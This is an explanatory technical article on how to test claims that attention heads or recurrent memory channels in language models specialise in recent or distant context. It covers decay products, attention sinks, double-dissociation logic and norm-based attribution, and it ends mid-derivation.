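# How to check claims that parts of a neural network specialise in recent or distant information

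## The parts of a network that are said to specialise

A neural network that processes text has to combine what it has just received with what it received hundreds or thousands of words earlier. Researchers often report that some parts of a network handle recent input and others handle much earlier input. They have made such claims about transformers, the design behind most current language models, and about recurrent networks, which carry a memory of fixed size through the text instead of keeping the whole text available. Engineers act on these claims. For example, a team that believes a few memory channels hold information from distant text will adjust only those channels when the model does badly on long documents.

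The evidence for specialisation may be a picture of where a part takes its input from, a table of how fast a memory fades, a classifier trained on the part's activity, or an experiment that switches the part off. Judging any of these requires some understanding of the arithmetic each part performs on a piece of text and how its output reaches the model's prediction.

### Tokens and loss

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual score is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Losses computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. The loss on a single token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 nats if the probability was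 0.05.

Most experiments on components report a change in loss. A rise of 1 nat means the probability of the right token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) suppressed the output of selected memory heads in the recurrent model Mamba-2, which changed the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, or factors of roughly 4.5 to 1,500. Disturbing an internal signal of the same heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, a factor of 1.17.

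Average loss can hide a large effect on a small share of tokens. If only 2% of tokens depend on distant text, and removing a component raises the loss by 1 nat on those tokens alone, the average loss rises by 0.02 nats.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer reads the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into scores for the next token. Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out as follows (leaving aside a rescaling step):

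stream after layer L = token vector + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

The MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) in that sum process each position separately, so information can move between positions only through attention. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, using statistics of pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

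An attention layer contains several heads, which run side by side and each add their own output to the stream. At position i, one head works like this:

1. For the current position and every earlier position j, it multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix. The result is the value vector v_j.
2. It compares a query vector from position i with a key vector from each position j. A softmax function turns the scores into attention weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to 1.
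3. It adds up the value vectors in those proportions: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
4. A last matrix converts r_i into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

A head's attention weights determine which positions it draws on, and the value vectors determine what it takes from them, so a token's weight alone doesn't show how much it contributes. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 1, 1 and 20. The contributions then have lengths 0.7, 0.2 and 2.0, and the token with the smallest weight supplies most of the output. Attention sinks are a well-known example of the reverse, in which early tokens receive a large weight but contribute little content.

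A claim about distance can refer to how far back a head attends or to how far back the information it reads originated. These can differ because, by the second layer, the stream at position j no longer holds only token j. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the basic arrangement, in which a first-layer head writes to the stream and a second-layer head reads what it wrote. A head that puts all its weight on the previous token may therefore pick up information that an earlier head fetched from 500 tokens back.

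### Recurrent channels

A recurrent network keeps no list of earlier tokens. It keeps a state and updates it at every token. For a single channel holding a single number h, the update is

h_t = a_t h_(t-1) + b_t x_t

Here x_t is the channel's input at token t, b_t sets how strongly that input enters the state, and a_t is the decay factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the previous state. The output is y_t = c_t h_t, where c_t sets how strongly the state h_t enters the output.

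*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) makes all three depend on the current token. The decay factor is a_t = exp(Δ_t A), where A is a learned negative number and Δ_t is a positive step size computed from the current input. A large step pushes a_t towards 0 and resets the state, while a small one keeps a_t near 1, so the state persists and the current input has little effect on it.

What becomes of an old input? Start with an empty state and write out the first few steps:

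h_1 = b_1 x_1

h_2 = a_2 b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2

h_3 = a_3 a_2 b_1 x_1 + a_3 b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3

Each new token multiplies everything already stored by one more factor. An input from k tokens back therefore arrives multiplied by the k decay factors since:

a_t × a_(t-1) × … × a_(t-k+1)

If every factor is 0.99, 37% of the input is left after 100 tokens, compared with about 0.003% if every factor is 0.9. A single token can also remove most of the remaining input, because 99 factors of 0.99 and one of 0.01 leave 0.4%. The retention times that researchers quote for channels summarise this product.

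Putting the expansion into the output gives

y_t = Σ_j [ c_t × (a_t × … × a_(j+1)) × b_j ] x_j

which has the same shape as the attention head's sum, with a coefficient for each earlier token multiplying something taken from that token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived this form and treat the bracket as a hidden attention weight. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, arrived at it from the attention side: drop the softmax, multiply each attention score by the product of the decay factors in between, and the result is a recurrent layer. In this matching c_t plays the part of the query, b_j of the key and x_j of the value. *Mamba-3* (2026) extends the design and keeps the correspondence, with a richer pattern in place of the plain product.

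The comparison with attention therefore has a mathematical basis, but it also has limits. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) identifies the main one, which is that attention normalises its weights to sum to 1, while Mamba scales its coefficients by decay. Mamba's coefficients can also be negative, and the decay product can never grow with distance. An attention head can put nearly all its weight on the token just before the last 900, but in Mamba the decay product for that token cannot exceed the product for any later token. If the older token contributes more to a channel than a later one, the difference has to come from b_j or from the input itself.

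### What counts as a component

A component, here, is any part of a network about which somebody makes a claim. The natural unit differs between designs.

| Design | Usual component | What governs how far back it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention head | Attention weights, computed afresh at each position |
| Mamba-1 | Channel | Decay factors of the channel's own state coordinates |
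| Mamba-2 | Head, a group of channels sharing one gate | One decay factor per token for the whole head |
| LSTM | Gated unit | The unit's forget gate |
| Hybrid model | Whole layer or branch | Attention weights or decay factors, according to its type |

A claim about one slow component covers a much larger share of a layer in Mamba-2 than in Mamba-1, because the component is a head in Mamba-2 and a single channel in Mamba-1. A head typically spans 64 or 128 channels. Jiang and Zhang count 1,536 channels per layer in the smallest Mamba-1 model they tested and 5,120 in the largest, compared with 24 to 80 heads per layer in Mamba-2.

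Even a Mamba-1 channel can be divided further. Its state has several coordinates, each with its own decay, and the h above stands for just one of them. A channel can have both fast-decaying and slow-decaying coordinates, and a single figure for the channel averages over them. Before the recurrence, Mamba layers also pass their input through a short convolution, which mixes the last few tokens using fixed weights. This lets very recent input affect the output in a way that the decay factors don't describe.

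LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) are an older recurrent design. Gu and Dao prove that the simplest case of their channel reduces to the classical gate of such networks,

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t

with 1 − g_t as the decay factor. An LSTM proper has separate gates for forgetting and for writing, and both depend on the layer's own output at the previous token. An early token can thus affect the state by changing later gates as well as by surviving in storage, and the product of forget gates misses that path.

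Hybrid models such as Jamba, Zamba and Hymba combine attention with Mamba. Jamba alternates attention layers with Mamba layers, and Hymba runs attention and Mamba side by side within a layer. Claims about hybrids tend to treat all the components of one type as a group, for instance that the attention layers do the long-range retrieval.

*StateX* (2025) describes how a Mamba-2 layer sums its heads' outputs and adds the total to a running vector, as a transformer layer does. An experimenter can therefore remove one head's term from the sum in either design, which makes comparison across these designs easier.

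A part that has a name in the architecture does not necessarily have only one function. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into heads, neurons or layers, because a single head can serve several functions and several heads can share one. A claim may therefore be true of a set of heads even if it is false of each head in the set.

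### Slow decay and long-range work

Consider two statements about the same part of a recurrent network:

- This channel decays slowly.
- This channel does the model's long-range work.

Anyone with the decay factors can check the first claim. The second claim is about what the model's predictions depend on, and it does not follow from the first.

The model in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) has 15 memory heads. On held-out text, six had retention times of 1 to 3 tokens, and the other nine ranged from 5 to 322. The paper calls these groups a fast pool and a slow pool. It adds that an ablation, which nobody had run, would be needed to show that the slow pool is used for long-range prediction, "as opposed to merely being capable of it".

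*LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) multiplies together each channel's decay factors over the length of the training texts and labels a channel "global" if the product stays above a threshold. It describes the global channels as "primarily responsible" for Mamba's ability to handle long contexts. By itself, this test shows only that the global channels decay slowly. The paper also reports higher scores on long documents after altering the memory of those channels, which is a better reason to think the channels matter.

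In the expansion, an old input's coefficient in the output is the product of the reading strength c_t, the decay product and the writing strength b_j, so slow decay alone does not make the coefficient large. Take a channel with a constant decay factor of 0.999 whose writing and reading strengths multiply to 0.001, and another with a decay factor of 0.98 whose strengths multiply to 1. For an input 100 tokens back, the slow channel's coefficient is 0.0009 and the faster channel's is 0.13, about 150 times as large. The slow channel's coefficient is larger only for inputs more than about 360 tokens back, where both coefficients are below 0.001.

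Even if the slow channel passes on a sizeable signal, later layers may not use it, or another component may supply the same information, so that removing the channel would not hurt the network's performance. The signal may also have little to do with particular distant words. For example, a channel that tracks whether the text is in French needs a long memory, but the last ten words are usually enough to identify the language.

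The inference also fails in the other direction. In a stack of layers, a channel that retains information for at most three tokens can receive information that an earlier layer has kept for a thousand, and pass it on when it is needed for a prediction. Its decay factors would class it as local, but removing it would still damage long-range prediction.

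## Stating the claim so that it can fail

A researcher who writes that some memory heads "handle long-range context" may mean that they decay slowly, that they do long-range work, or something else. The table gives five versions of the claim in order of strength. S is a set of slow components, F is a set of fast ones in the same network, and the distance is 500 tokens.

| | Claim | What would refute it |
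|---|---|---|
| 1 | The weights or decay factors of S have a long pattern | On new text, S attends mostly to the last 500 tokens, or its retention times are shorter than that |
| 2 | The activity of S carries information from more than 500 tokens back | Changing that distant text leaves the activity of S the same |
| 3 | The network uses S | Removing S leaves the loss unchanged |
| 4 | The network uses S more for distant text than for recent text | Removing S harms predictions that need recent text at least as much |
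| 5 | S and F divide the two ranges between them | One of the two sets matters at least as much as the other for both ranges |

A claim that part of a network specialises in recent or distant information can fail only once the researcher has specified the distance, the kind of text and the size of effect that counts. For example, "part S attends far back" is too vague to check, but anyone with the model's weights can test whether, on held-out novels, S puts at least half its attention weight more than 500 tokens back.

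A stronger claim on this list does not always imply the weaker ones. Claim 4 implies claim 3 but not claim 1, because a fast channel can satisfy claim 4 by relaying what an earlier layer has stored. Claim 2 does not imply claim 3, because later layers may ignore the component's signal. A null result on claim 3 is inconclusive if other components make up for the loss of S, an effect called self-repair.

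### Sorting tokens by the context they need

Testing claims 4 and 5 requires two groups of tokens, one that needs distant text and one that needs only recent text. To find them, an experimenter computes the loss on each token with all the preceding text, with only the last w tokens, and with only the last one or two. Here are some illustrative losses in nats, with w set to 1,000.

| Token | Full text | Last 1,000 tokens | Last 2 tokens | Class |
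|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surname last used 3,000 tokens earlier | 0.9 | 6.1 | 8.3 | Far-dependent |
| The second "time" in "from time to time" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.0 | Near-dependent |
| "Angeles" after "Los" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Neither |
| A surname on its first appearance | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.8 | Neither |

*Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) identifies far-dependent tokens with a rule from an earlier measure called LongPPL. A token qualifies if its loss with about 4,000 tokens of context exceeds its full-context loss by more than 2.0 nats, and its full-context loss is below 2.0 nats. This means the distant text must make the right token at least 7.4 times as likely and raise its probability above 0.135. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains that the first condition picks tokens that clearly gain from the long context, and the second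 drops tokens that stay hard to predict even with all of it.

A matching rule for near-dependent tokens would require the loss to change very little at the w-token cut and rise by more than 2.0 nats at the two-token cut, with the same limit on full-context loss. Without the two-token condition, the near group would fill up with cases like "Los Angeles", which the model can predict with almost no memory. Removing any memory component would leave those predictions intact, so every removal would seem to hurt the far-dependent tokens more.

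The choice of scale also affects which tokens count as long-range. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) uses the change in a token's probability, while LongPPL uses the change in its log-probability. A token that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.4 in probability, which is a large shift, but only 0.59 nats, so it fails the LongPPL rule. A token that goes from 0.001 to 0.01 gains 2.3 nats but only 0.009 in probability.

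The choice of w should follow from the claim. If S has retention times of about 500 tokens, a cut at 4,000 selects tokens whose evidence lies mostly beyond the reach of S, so a small effect from removing S would be little evidence for or against the claim. With a cut at 50, many of the "far" tokens depend on something in the same paragraph, which F may reach too. It makes the most sense to set w between the reach of F and the reach of S, and to repeat the test at one or two other values. Language has no obvious boundary between near and far. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that predictions keep improving as the context grows, even at 32,000 tokens. A cut also makes the text begin mid-sentence, which may cause part of the rise in loss, especially when only two tokens remain.

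The tested model is a poor choice for doing the sorting if it makes little use of distant text. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) discusses a related ambiguity in curves of loss against position, which can go flat either because the extra text is useless for the prediction or because the model cannot use it. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) gives an extreme case, a transformer with local attention whose predictions hardly changed when the experimenters altered up to about 6,000 tokens of distant text. Sorting with that model would label almost nothing as far-dependent, whatever the text contained.

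Selection noise is another reason not to select tokens using the model being tested. A token's loss in any one model depends partly on chance, so a rule that requires a low full-context loss selects tokens to which this model happened to assign a high probability. Almost any disturbance removes this chance advantage, so the loss on the selected tokens rises whichever component the experimenter removes. The rise may differ between the two token classes, and that difference can be mistaken for specialisation in one range.

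A second model's lucky guesses will mostly be on other tokens. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* uses the open model Qwen2-72B-Instruct to label the tokens, and fixes the labels before comparing its own models. Because two models can split the same text into different tokens, it labels a token as far-dependent only if the whole token lies inside a stretch of text that Qwen selected. However, a large model may use distant clues that the tested model cannot. Removing S would then have little effect on those tokens, because the tested model never used the distant text for them. The experimenter should therefore check that giving the tested model the full context lowers its average loss on the selected tokens.

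Strict selection rules also leave few tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* found that documents with fewer than 10 selected tokens often gave unstable estimates, which were occasionally extremely large.

The selected tokens are also a mixed group. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* reports that context beyond 2,000 tokens improved predictions for three kinds of token: rare tokens, tokens inside words that the vocabulary splits into pieces, and tokens that the model can copy only from distant text. Copied tokens overlapped very little with the other two kinds. So if the far group consists mainly of repeated names and the near group of stock phrases, a head that copies names will look like a long-range head even if distance makes no difference to it. Comparing names last used 50 tokens ago with names last used 3,000 tokens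 ago would remove most of that confusion.

### The contrast and the double dissociation

Let D_far(X) be the average rise in loss on far-dependent tokens when an experimenter removes X, for instance by setting its output to an average value, and let D_near(X) be the rise on near-dependent tokens. The contrast between S and F is

[D_far(S) − D_near(S)] − [D_far(F) − D_near(F)]

The first bracket is the extra harm that removing S does to far-dependent tokens. It could be positive merely because those tokens are fragile and any removal harms them more. The second bracket is the same quantity for F, and subtracting it takes out the harm from fragility that is common to both removals.

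The terms can also go in a different order:

[D_far(S) − D_far(F)] + [D_near(F) − D_near(S)]

A double dissociation requires both of these brackets to be positive, meaning that removing S harms far-dependent tokens more than removing F does, and removing F harms near-dependent tokens more than removing S does. The contrast only requires their sum to be positive. If S matters more to the network overall, so that removing it does more harm than removing F on both kinds of token, the contrast is still positive as long as the difference is larger on far-dependent tokens.

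Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have faced the same problem. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes Karl Lashley's experiments on rats in mazes. Lesions covering more than 15% of the cortex impaired the habit of running a complex maze, but the habit of running a simpler one survived lesions of up to 50%. The difference in difficulty explains this result without assuming that each maze depends on a separate region. In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber raised the same worry about patients with temporal-lobe damage who had trouble telling things apart by sight but not by touch, since vision might just be more vulnerable to damage. He asked for a second group of patients with damage elsewhere and the reverse pattern, and called the combination a double dissociation.

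Even then, the definition needs care, because a single system can produce what looks like a division of labour. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, shows how this can happen when removing S harms far-dependent tokens more than near-dependent ones and removing F does the opposite (claim 4 for S and its mirror image for F). Both ranges might rely on the same resource, with near-range prediction declining steadily as damage increases and far-range prediction withstanding mild damage before dropping sharply. If removing F causes mild damage and removing S causes severe damage, the first harms near-range prediction more and the second harms far-range prediction more. Comparing the two removals on the same tokens can rule this explanation out. More damage to a single resource cannot improve performance, so the more severe removal would have to be at least as harmful on both kinds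 of token.

Comparing effects within one class of token also helps when the classes differ in difficulty. The loss on a far-dependent token may be able to rise by 5 nats before the model does no better than it would without the distant text, while the loss on a near-dependent token may be able to rise by only 2. It is then unclear whether a rise of 1 nat should count the same for both. Dividing each rise by the largest possible rise for its class can reverse the result. For example, suppose removing S raises the loss by 2 nats on far-dependent tokens and 1 on near-dependent ones, and removing F raises it by 0.6 and 0.1. The contrast is +0.5 in nats but −0.17 after the division. A double dissociation survives any such rescaling, because each of its two comparisons stays within one class of token.

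### Double dissociations in damaged networks

The main objection to relying on double dissociations comes from experiments on artificial networks. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings. Two patients with opposite reading problems motivated the study. One could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while the other could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones (Bullinaria, 2005, *Connectionist Neuropsychology*). A natural explanation is that abstract and concrete words have separate modules in the brain.

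The network had no such modules. It learned 40 words, some concrete and some abstract. Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to a set of "clean-up" units, which refine a word's meaning, mainly harmed concrete words. The meanings of concrete words had more features, so these words made more use of the clean-up units, while abstract words depended more on the direct route.

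Plaut also warned against drawing conclusions from single cases, because lesions of the same size can have different effects. Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that the apparent double dissociations in their own single-mechanism network are just the tails of a bell curve. If an experimenter damages a network in many random ways, some lesions will happen to hurt one task more and some the other. Anyone who tests 200 attention heads and reports the two with the most opposite effects risks mistaking this chance variation for specialisation.

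Bullinaria replies to Plaut that the two sites of damage did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so they disagree mostly about whether to call the sites modules. He is more critical of double dissociations in small networks, where a single unit can contribute so much to the output that removing it makes performance vary wildly, and convincing double dissociations can appear by accident. When he and Nick Chater enlarged such networks, these became single dissociations. Avoiding the accidental effects took tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required.

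Davies accepts that a double dissociation never proves separate modules. He treats it as evidence for whichever explanation fits best, and gives several that involve no clean separation. Two parts may both serve both tasks, with one task depending more on the first part and the other on the second. Or there may be no distinct parts. For example, one patient can be blind at 15 degrees from the centre of vision and another at 9 degrees, which makes a perfect double dissociation, yet both spots belong to one continuous visual field. Memory channels may resemble this last case, with retention times that vary continuously from 2 to 2,000 tokens. A researcher who removes the channels at the two ends of that range could then find a double dissociation even though there are not two kinds of channel.

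Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to uncover structure, and that each case must be judged on its merits. This is closer to Davies's view than it may seem. For claim 5, a double dissociation that holds up on new text is still good evidence that the network relies on S and F in different proportions for the two ranges. It also rules out the explanation that S and F are interchangeable shares of one resource, with S the larger share. It doesn't show that S does only long-range work, or that there is a boundary between slow and fast.

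### Separate modules that hardly specialise

A network can also have clearly separate parts that do not divide the work. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small recurrent networks in which specialisation should have been easy. Each network had two modules of 25 neurons, with dense connections within each module and sparse connections between them. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

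The experimenters varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. This sets a standard measure of structural separation:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the connections disappear. They then measured in three ways how strongly each module was tied to each digit:

- **Probing:** they froze the network and trained a separate classifier to read a digit from one module's activity.
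- **Ablation:** they trained one classifier on both modules, masked one module and recorded how far accuracy on each digit fell.
- **Correlation:** they kept one digit the same, varied the other, and recorded how similar the module's activity stayed.

For each measure, they rescaled the scores so that 0 meant no link and 1 meant a perfect link. They then subtracted each module's score on digit 1 from its score on digit 0, and halved the absolute difference between the two modules' results. With the ablation scores, this is half the contrast described above, and it has the same weakness, since it can be positive when one module matters more for both digits.

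All three measures showed only weak specialisation even at Q above 0.4, which counts as very modular, and rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to about 70 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, and a single connection each way gives 0.498. The study's 2021 preprint also reported that structural separation did not guarantee specialisation except at extreme levels. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* similarly finds, in theory worked out for linear networks, that building modules into a network does not guarantee that they specialise.

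Specialisation also grew when the modules had few neurons or few connections to each other, and it disappeared when the two digits were usually the same. When each module had its own output, one module often made all the decisions, which required it to have information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and supplying context are arguably also specialised roles, though their measures don't detect them.

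It is unclear how far this carries over to slow and fast memory, because the networks were tiny and their two modules were built alike. Channels with different decay factors have different limits, since a fast channel cannot itself store anything for a thousand tokens. That gives a network more reason to divide the work by range, but it can still use a slow channel for recent text as well.

Specialisation also changed while the networks were running. With many connections, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. In another experiment the digits appeared at random times, and while only one digit was visible, both modules came to specialise in it. A slow memory head might similarly carry information about recent text in the first few hundred tokens of a document, when there is nothing distant to remember, and about distant text later on. A claim about such a head should therefore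 state which token positions the experimenter averaged over.

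## Reading how far back an attention head looks

The weakest of the five claims is that a head's attention weights extend far back in the text. A researcher can check this without an experiment, but has to summarise the weights, because a head produces one for every pair of tokens, or about two million for a text of 2,000 tokens. The usual summaries can make a head that draws on the last four tokens look like one that draws on text a thousand tokens back.

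### Mean distance, window share and the uniform head

The most common summary is the mean attention distance. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, computed it for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model:

D = Σ_i Σ_j A_ij (i − j) / Σ_i Σ_j A_ij

The sums run over every position i and every position j up to i, so each pair of tokens counts in proportion to the attention weight between them.

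Another summary is the share of weight that falls outside a recent window of w tokens. Park and Park (2026), in *PRISM*, a proposal for an optical chip that speeds up long-context models, write it as

R = 1 − (1/T) Σ_t Σ_j A_tj, with j running from t − w (or from 1, near the start) to t

where T is the length of the test text. They class a head as a retrieval head, one that needs the whole text, if R exceeds a threshold, typically 0.1. The other heads are "streaming" heads, which can work from a short store of recent tokens.

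A head can score high on both measures without selecting anything. Suppose a head at position t spreads its weight equally over the t − 1 earlier tokens. Their distances are 1, 2, and so on up to t − 1, so the mean is

D = (1 + 2 + … + (t − 1)) / (t − 1) = t/2

A head that attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones has a mean attention distance of about 1,000 tokens at position 2,001, with 87% of its weight more than 256 tokens back. Its weights would be the same for any text, so a large mean distance alone doesn't show that a head specialises in distant information. Reports of a head's mean distance should therefore include the uniform head's score on the same positions.

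Vig and Belinkov used single sentences averaging 27.7 tokens. In a sentence of that length, a head that weighted all available tokens equally would score about 7, averaged over all positions. Their highest-scoring head reached 14.2. Its entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its weight, was very low. This head focused on words in repeated phrases, which are often far apart, so its high score came from selecting distant tokens. Across all heads, however, distance rose with entropy (a correlation of 0.61). Many heads in the first two layers spread their weight widely, and Vig and Belinkov suggest that this may be why those layers scored higher on distance than the next three.

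A head's mean distance can also hide the shape of its attention pattern. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) describes heads with a mean distance above 12 as looking at very far tokens, in sentences of about 24 tokens. A footnote adds that a head giving half its weight to the first token and half to the last, at every position, would have a mean distance of 12. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) keeps more of the shape by describing each head of BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, with 21 numbers: the weight in each of 16 distance windows, the weight on the token itself, and the weight on each of four special tokens, including the comma and the full stop.

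### A head with an attention sink

Consider an invented head at position 2,001. It puts 0.60 of its weight on the first token, 2,000 tokens back, and 0.10 on each of the last four tokens. Its mean distance is

0.60 × 2,000 + 0.10 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 1,201

which is more than the uniform head scores. Now suppose that the first token is an attention sink, with a value vector of length 0.1, while the four recent tokens have value vectors of length 2.0. The first token contributes 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06, and each recent token contributes 0.10 × 2.0 = 0.20. The first token thus supplies 0.06 of a total of 0.86, or 7%.

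| Summary | Attention weights | Weights × value-vector lengths | First token left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 1,201 | 142 | 2.5 |
| Median distance | 2,000 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Share more than 256 tokens back | 60% | 7% | 0% |

Even after the correction for length, the mean distance is 142 tokens, although the head takes nothing from tokens near that distance. A 7% share at a distance of 2,000 tokens accounts for almost all of that mean. The median and the window share are far less sensitive to a small contribution from a very distant token.

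Park and Park's formula, as written, counts the first token as distant once the text is longer than the window. The invented head therefore has R = 0.60 at this position, well above the threshold for a retrieval head, even though Park and Park describe streaming heads as attending to nearby tokens and sinks. They found that over 90% of heads in the model Qwen2.5-7B passed a threshold of 0.3. By contrast, they note that DuoAttention, an earlier method that learns a gate for each head, picked out 25% to 50% of heads, depending on the type of model. Park and Park attribute the gap to different criteria, but sinks could account for part of it.

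Leaving out the first token also causes problems. Vig and Belinkov did so because it received 57% of all attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. In those heads, the distance score is based on less than 3% of the attention weight. A token other than the first may also be the sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation can attract large weights but often gathers information from the words before it, so a researcher who drops punctuation may be dropping content.

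It makes sense, then, to report the share of weight on the first token and any other sink, then the median distance and window shares for the remaining weight, both with and without the value-vector lengths, and to include the same figures for a uniform head. Measuring at two text lengths is a further check that takes little extra work. If the invented head keeps its pattern at position 4,001, its mean distance doubles to 2,401 and the uniform head's mean distance also doubles, but the median distance of the four recent tokens stays at 2.5.

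### Why sinks arise

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) explains that a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. The first token can take this weight because it is available from every later position and its content rarely matters.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the first token comes to attract the weight in the Llama and Qwen model families:

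1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text.
2. One or two early MLPs then write extremely large numbers into a few coordinates of its residual stream. In the seven models they checked, over 98% of vocabulary items set this off when they came first.
3. Later layers rescale the stream before reading it. The huge coordinates swamp the others, leaving almost the same vector whichever word came first.
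4. The first token's key is therefore nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that match it by default.

The value vector comes from the same rescaled stream, so it can carry very little about the text.

To find out what causes sinks, they also trained models of 7 billion parameters from scratch and recorded a "sink ratio", a measure of how common sinks are. Extra normalisation cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the sink ratio almost unchanged (46.0% before, 44.7% after). The huge activations in step 2 are therefore only one of the ways a sink can form.

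Context length mattered much more. The sink ratio fell to 13.0% when Sun and colleagues stopped computing the training loss on roughly the first 1,000 positions of each 4,096-token text, and to 1.2% when they left out roughly the first 2,000. They conclude that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction, since weight on the first token reduces the influence of other distant tokens. They also observe that heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, as the invented head does. If so, an uncorrected mean distance overstates how far back these heads look, and many of the heads it ranks highest will be local.

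### How large sinks are, and what gating does to them

Rizwan and colleagues recount measurements by Qiu and colleagues (2025) on a model with 15 billion parameters. On average, 46.7% of attention went to the first token, and in one layer 83% did. If attention were spread evenly over 2,000 tokens, the first token would get 0.05%. Qiu and colleagues added a gate, a multiplier on each head's output that the model computes from the current input. With the gate, a head no longer needs a sink in order to contribute nothing, and the first token's share fell to 4.8%. When all heads shared one gate score, the first token's share was 30.1%.

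Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in their models. A gate for each head cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4%, and a gate for each channel of a head's output cut it to 4.5%. Gates that did not depend on the input left it above 41%. None of the gates changed the quality of the models' predictions much. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports that models without gates develop the sink during training and that gating weakens it substantially.

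Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in models of about a million parameters, so it may depend on scale. Some other models have a learned sink parameter, an extra slot that can absorb spare attention weight. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can receive substantial attention despite this slot. Researchers therefore have to measure the first token's share of attention in each model.

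Gating also complicates the distance measures, because the gate acts after the head has combined its value vectors. A head might attend 1,500 tokens back only at positions where its gate is close to zero, so that attention would barely affect the output. When one gate covers the whole head, weighting each position by the gate's value corrects the average distance. A separate gate for each channel can also change which tokens contribute most to the output, so the researcher has to apply the gates to each token's contribution before measuring its length.

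### Measuring contributions by their length

The invented example's correction for value-vector length comes from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020). They apply the head's last matrix to each value vector before the sum instead of after it, and call the result f(x_j), where x_j is the vector at position j. The head's output is then y_i = Σ_j A_ij f(x_j). They measure each token's contribution by the norm (length) of A_ij f(x_j) instead of by A_ij alone.

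They applied this to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each. In a typical head, the length of f(x) varied modestly, with a standard deviation of 22% of its mean, and for most tokens the weight and the norm give similar results. The exceptions were the special tokens that open the input and separate its paragraphs, along with commas and full stops. These received very large weights but generally contributed little. For the separator, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so its vector tended to be shorter when it received more weight. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06.

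This fits what Clark and colleagues (2019) had proposed, that a head in BERT attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply. They had found that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT gives common words shorter vectors but not smaller weights. In a German-to-English translation model, the norms matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

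*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a similar product to compare 67 models. It multiplies a head's average attention to each position by the norm of what the head writes from that position. Because the average is over attending positions, the product shows which tokens a head draws on but not how far back they were from each attending position. A study of distance has to keep a separate value for each pair of positions.

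Norms still leave out several things. One is direction. Suppose every f(x_j) is the sum of a constant vector c and a small part u_j that depends on the token. Since the weights sum to 1, the output is

y_i = c + Σ_j A_ij u_j

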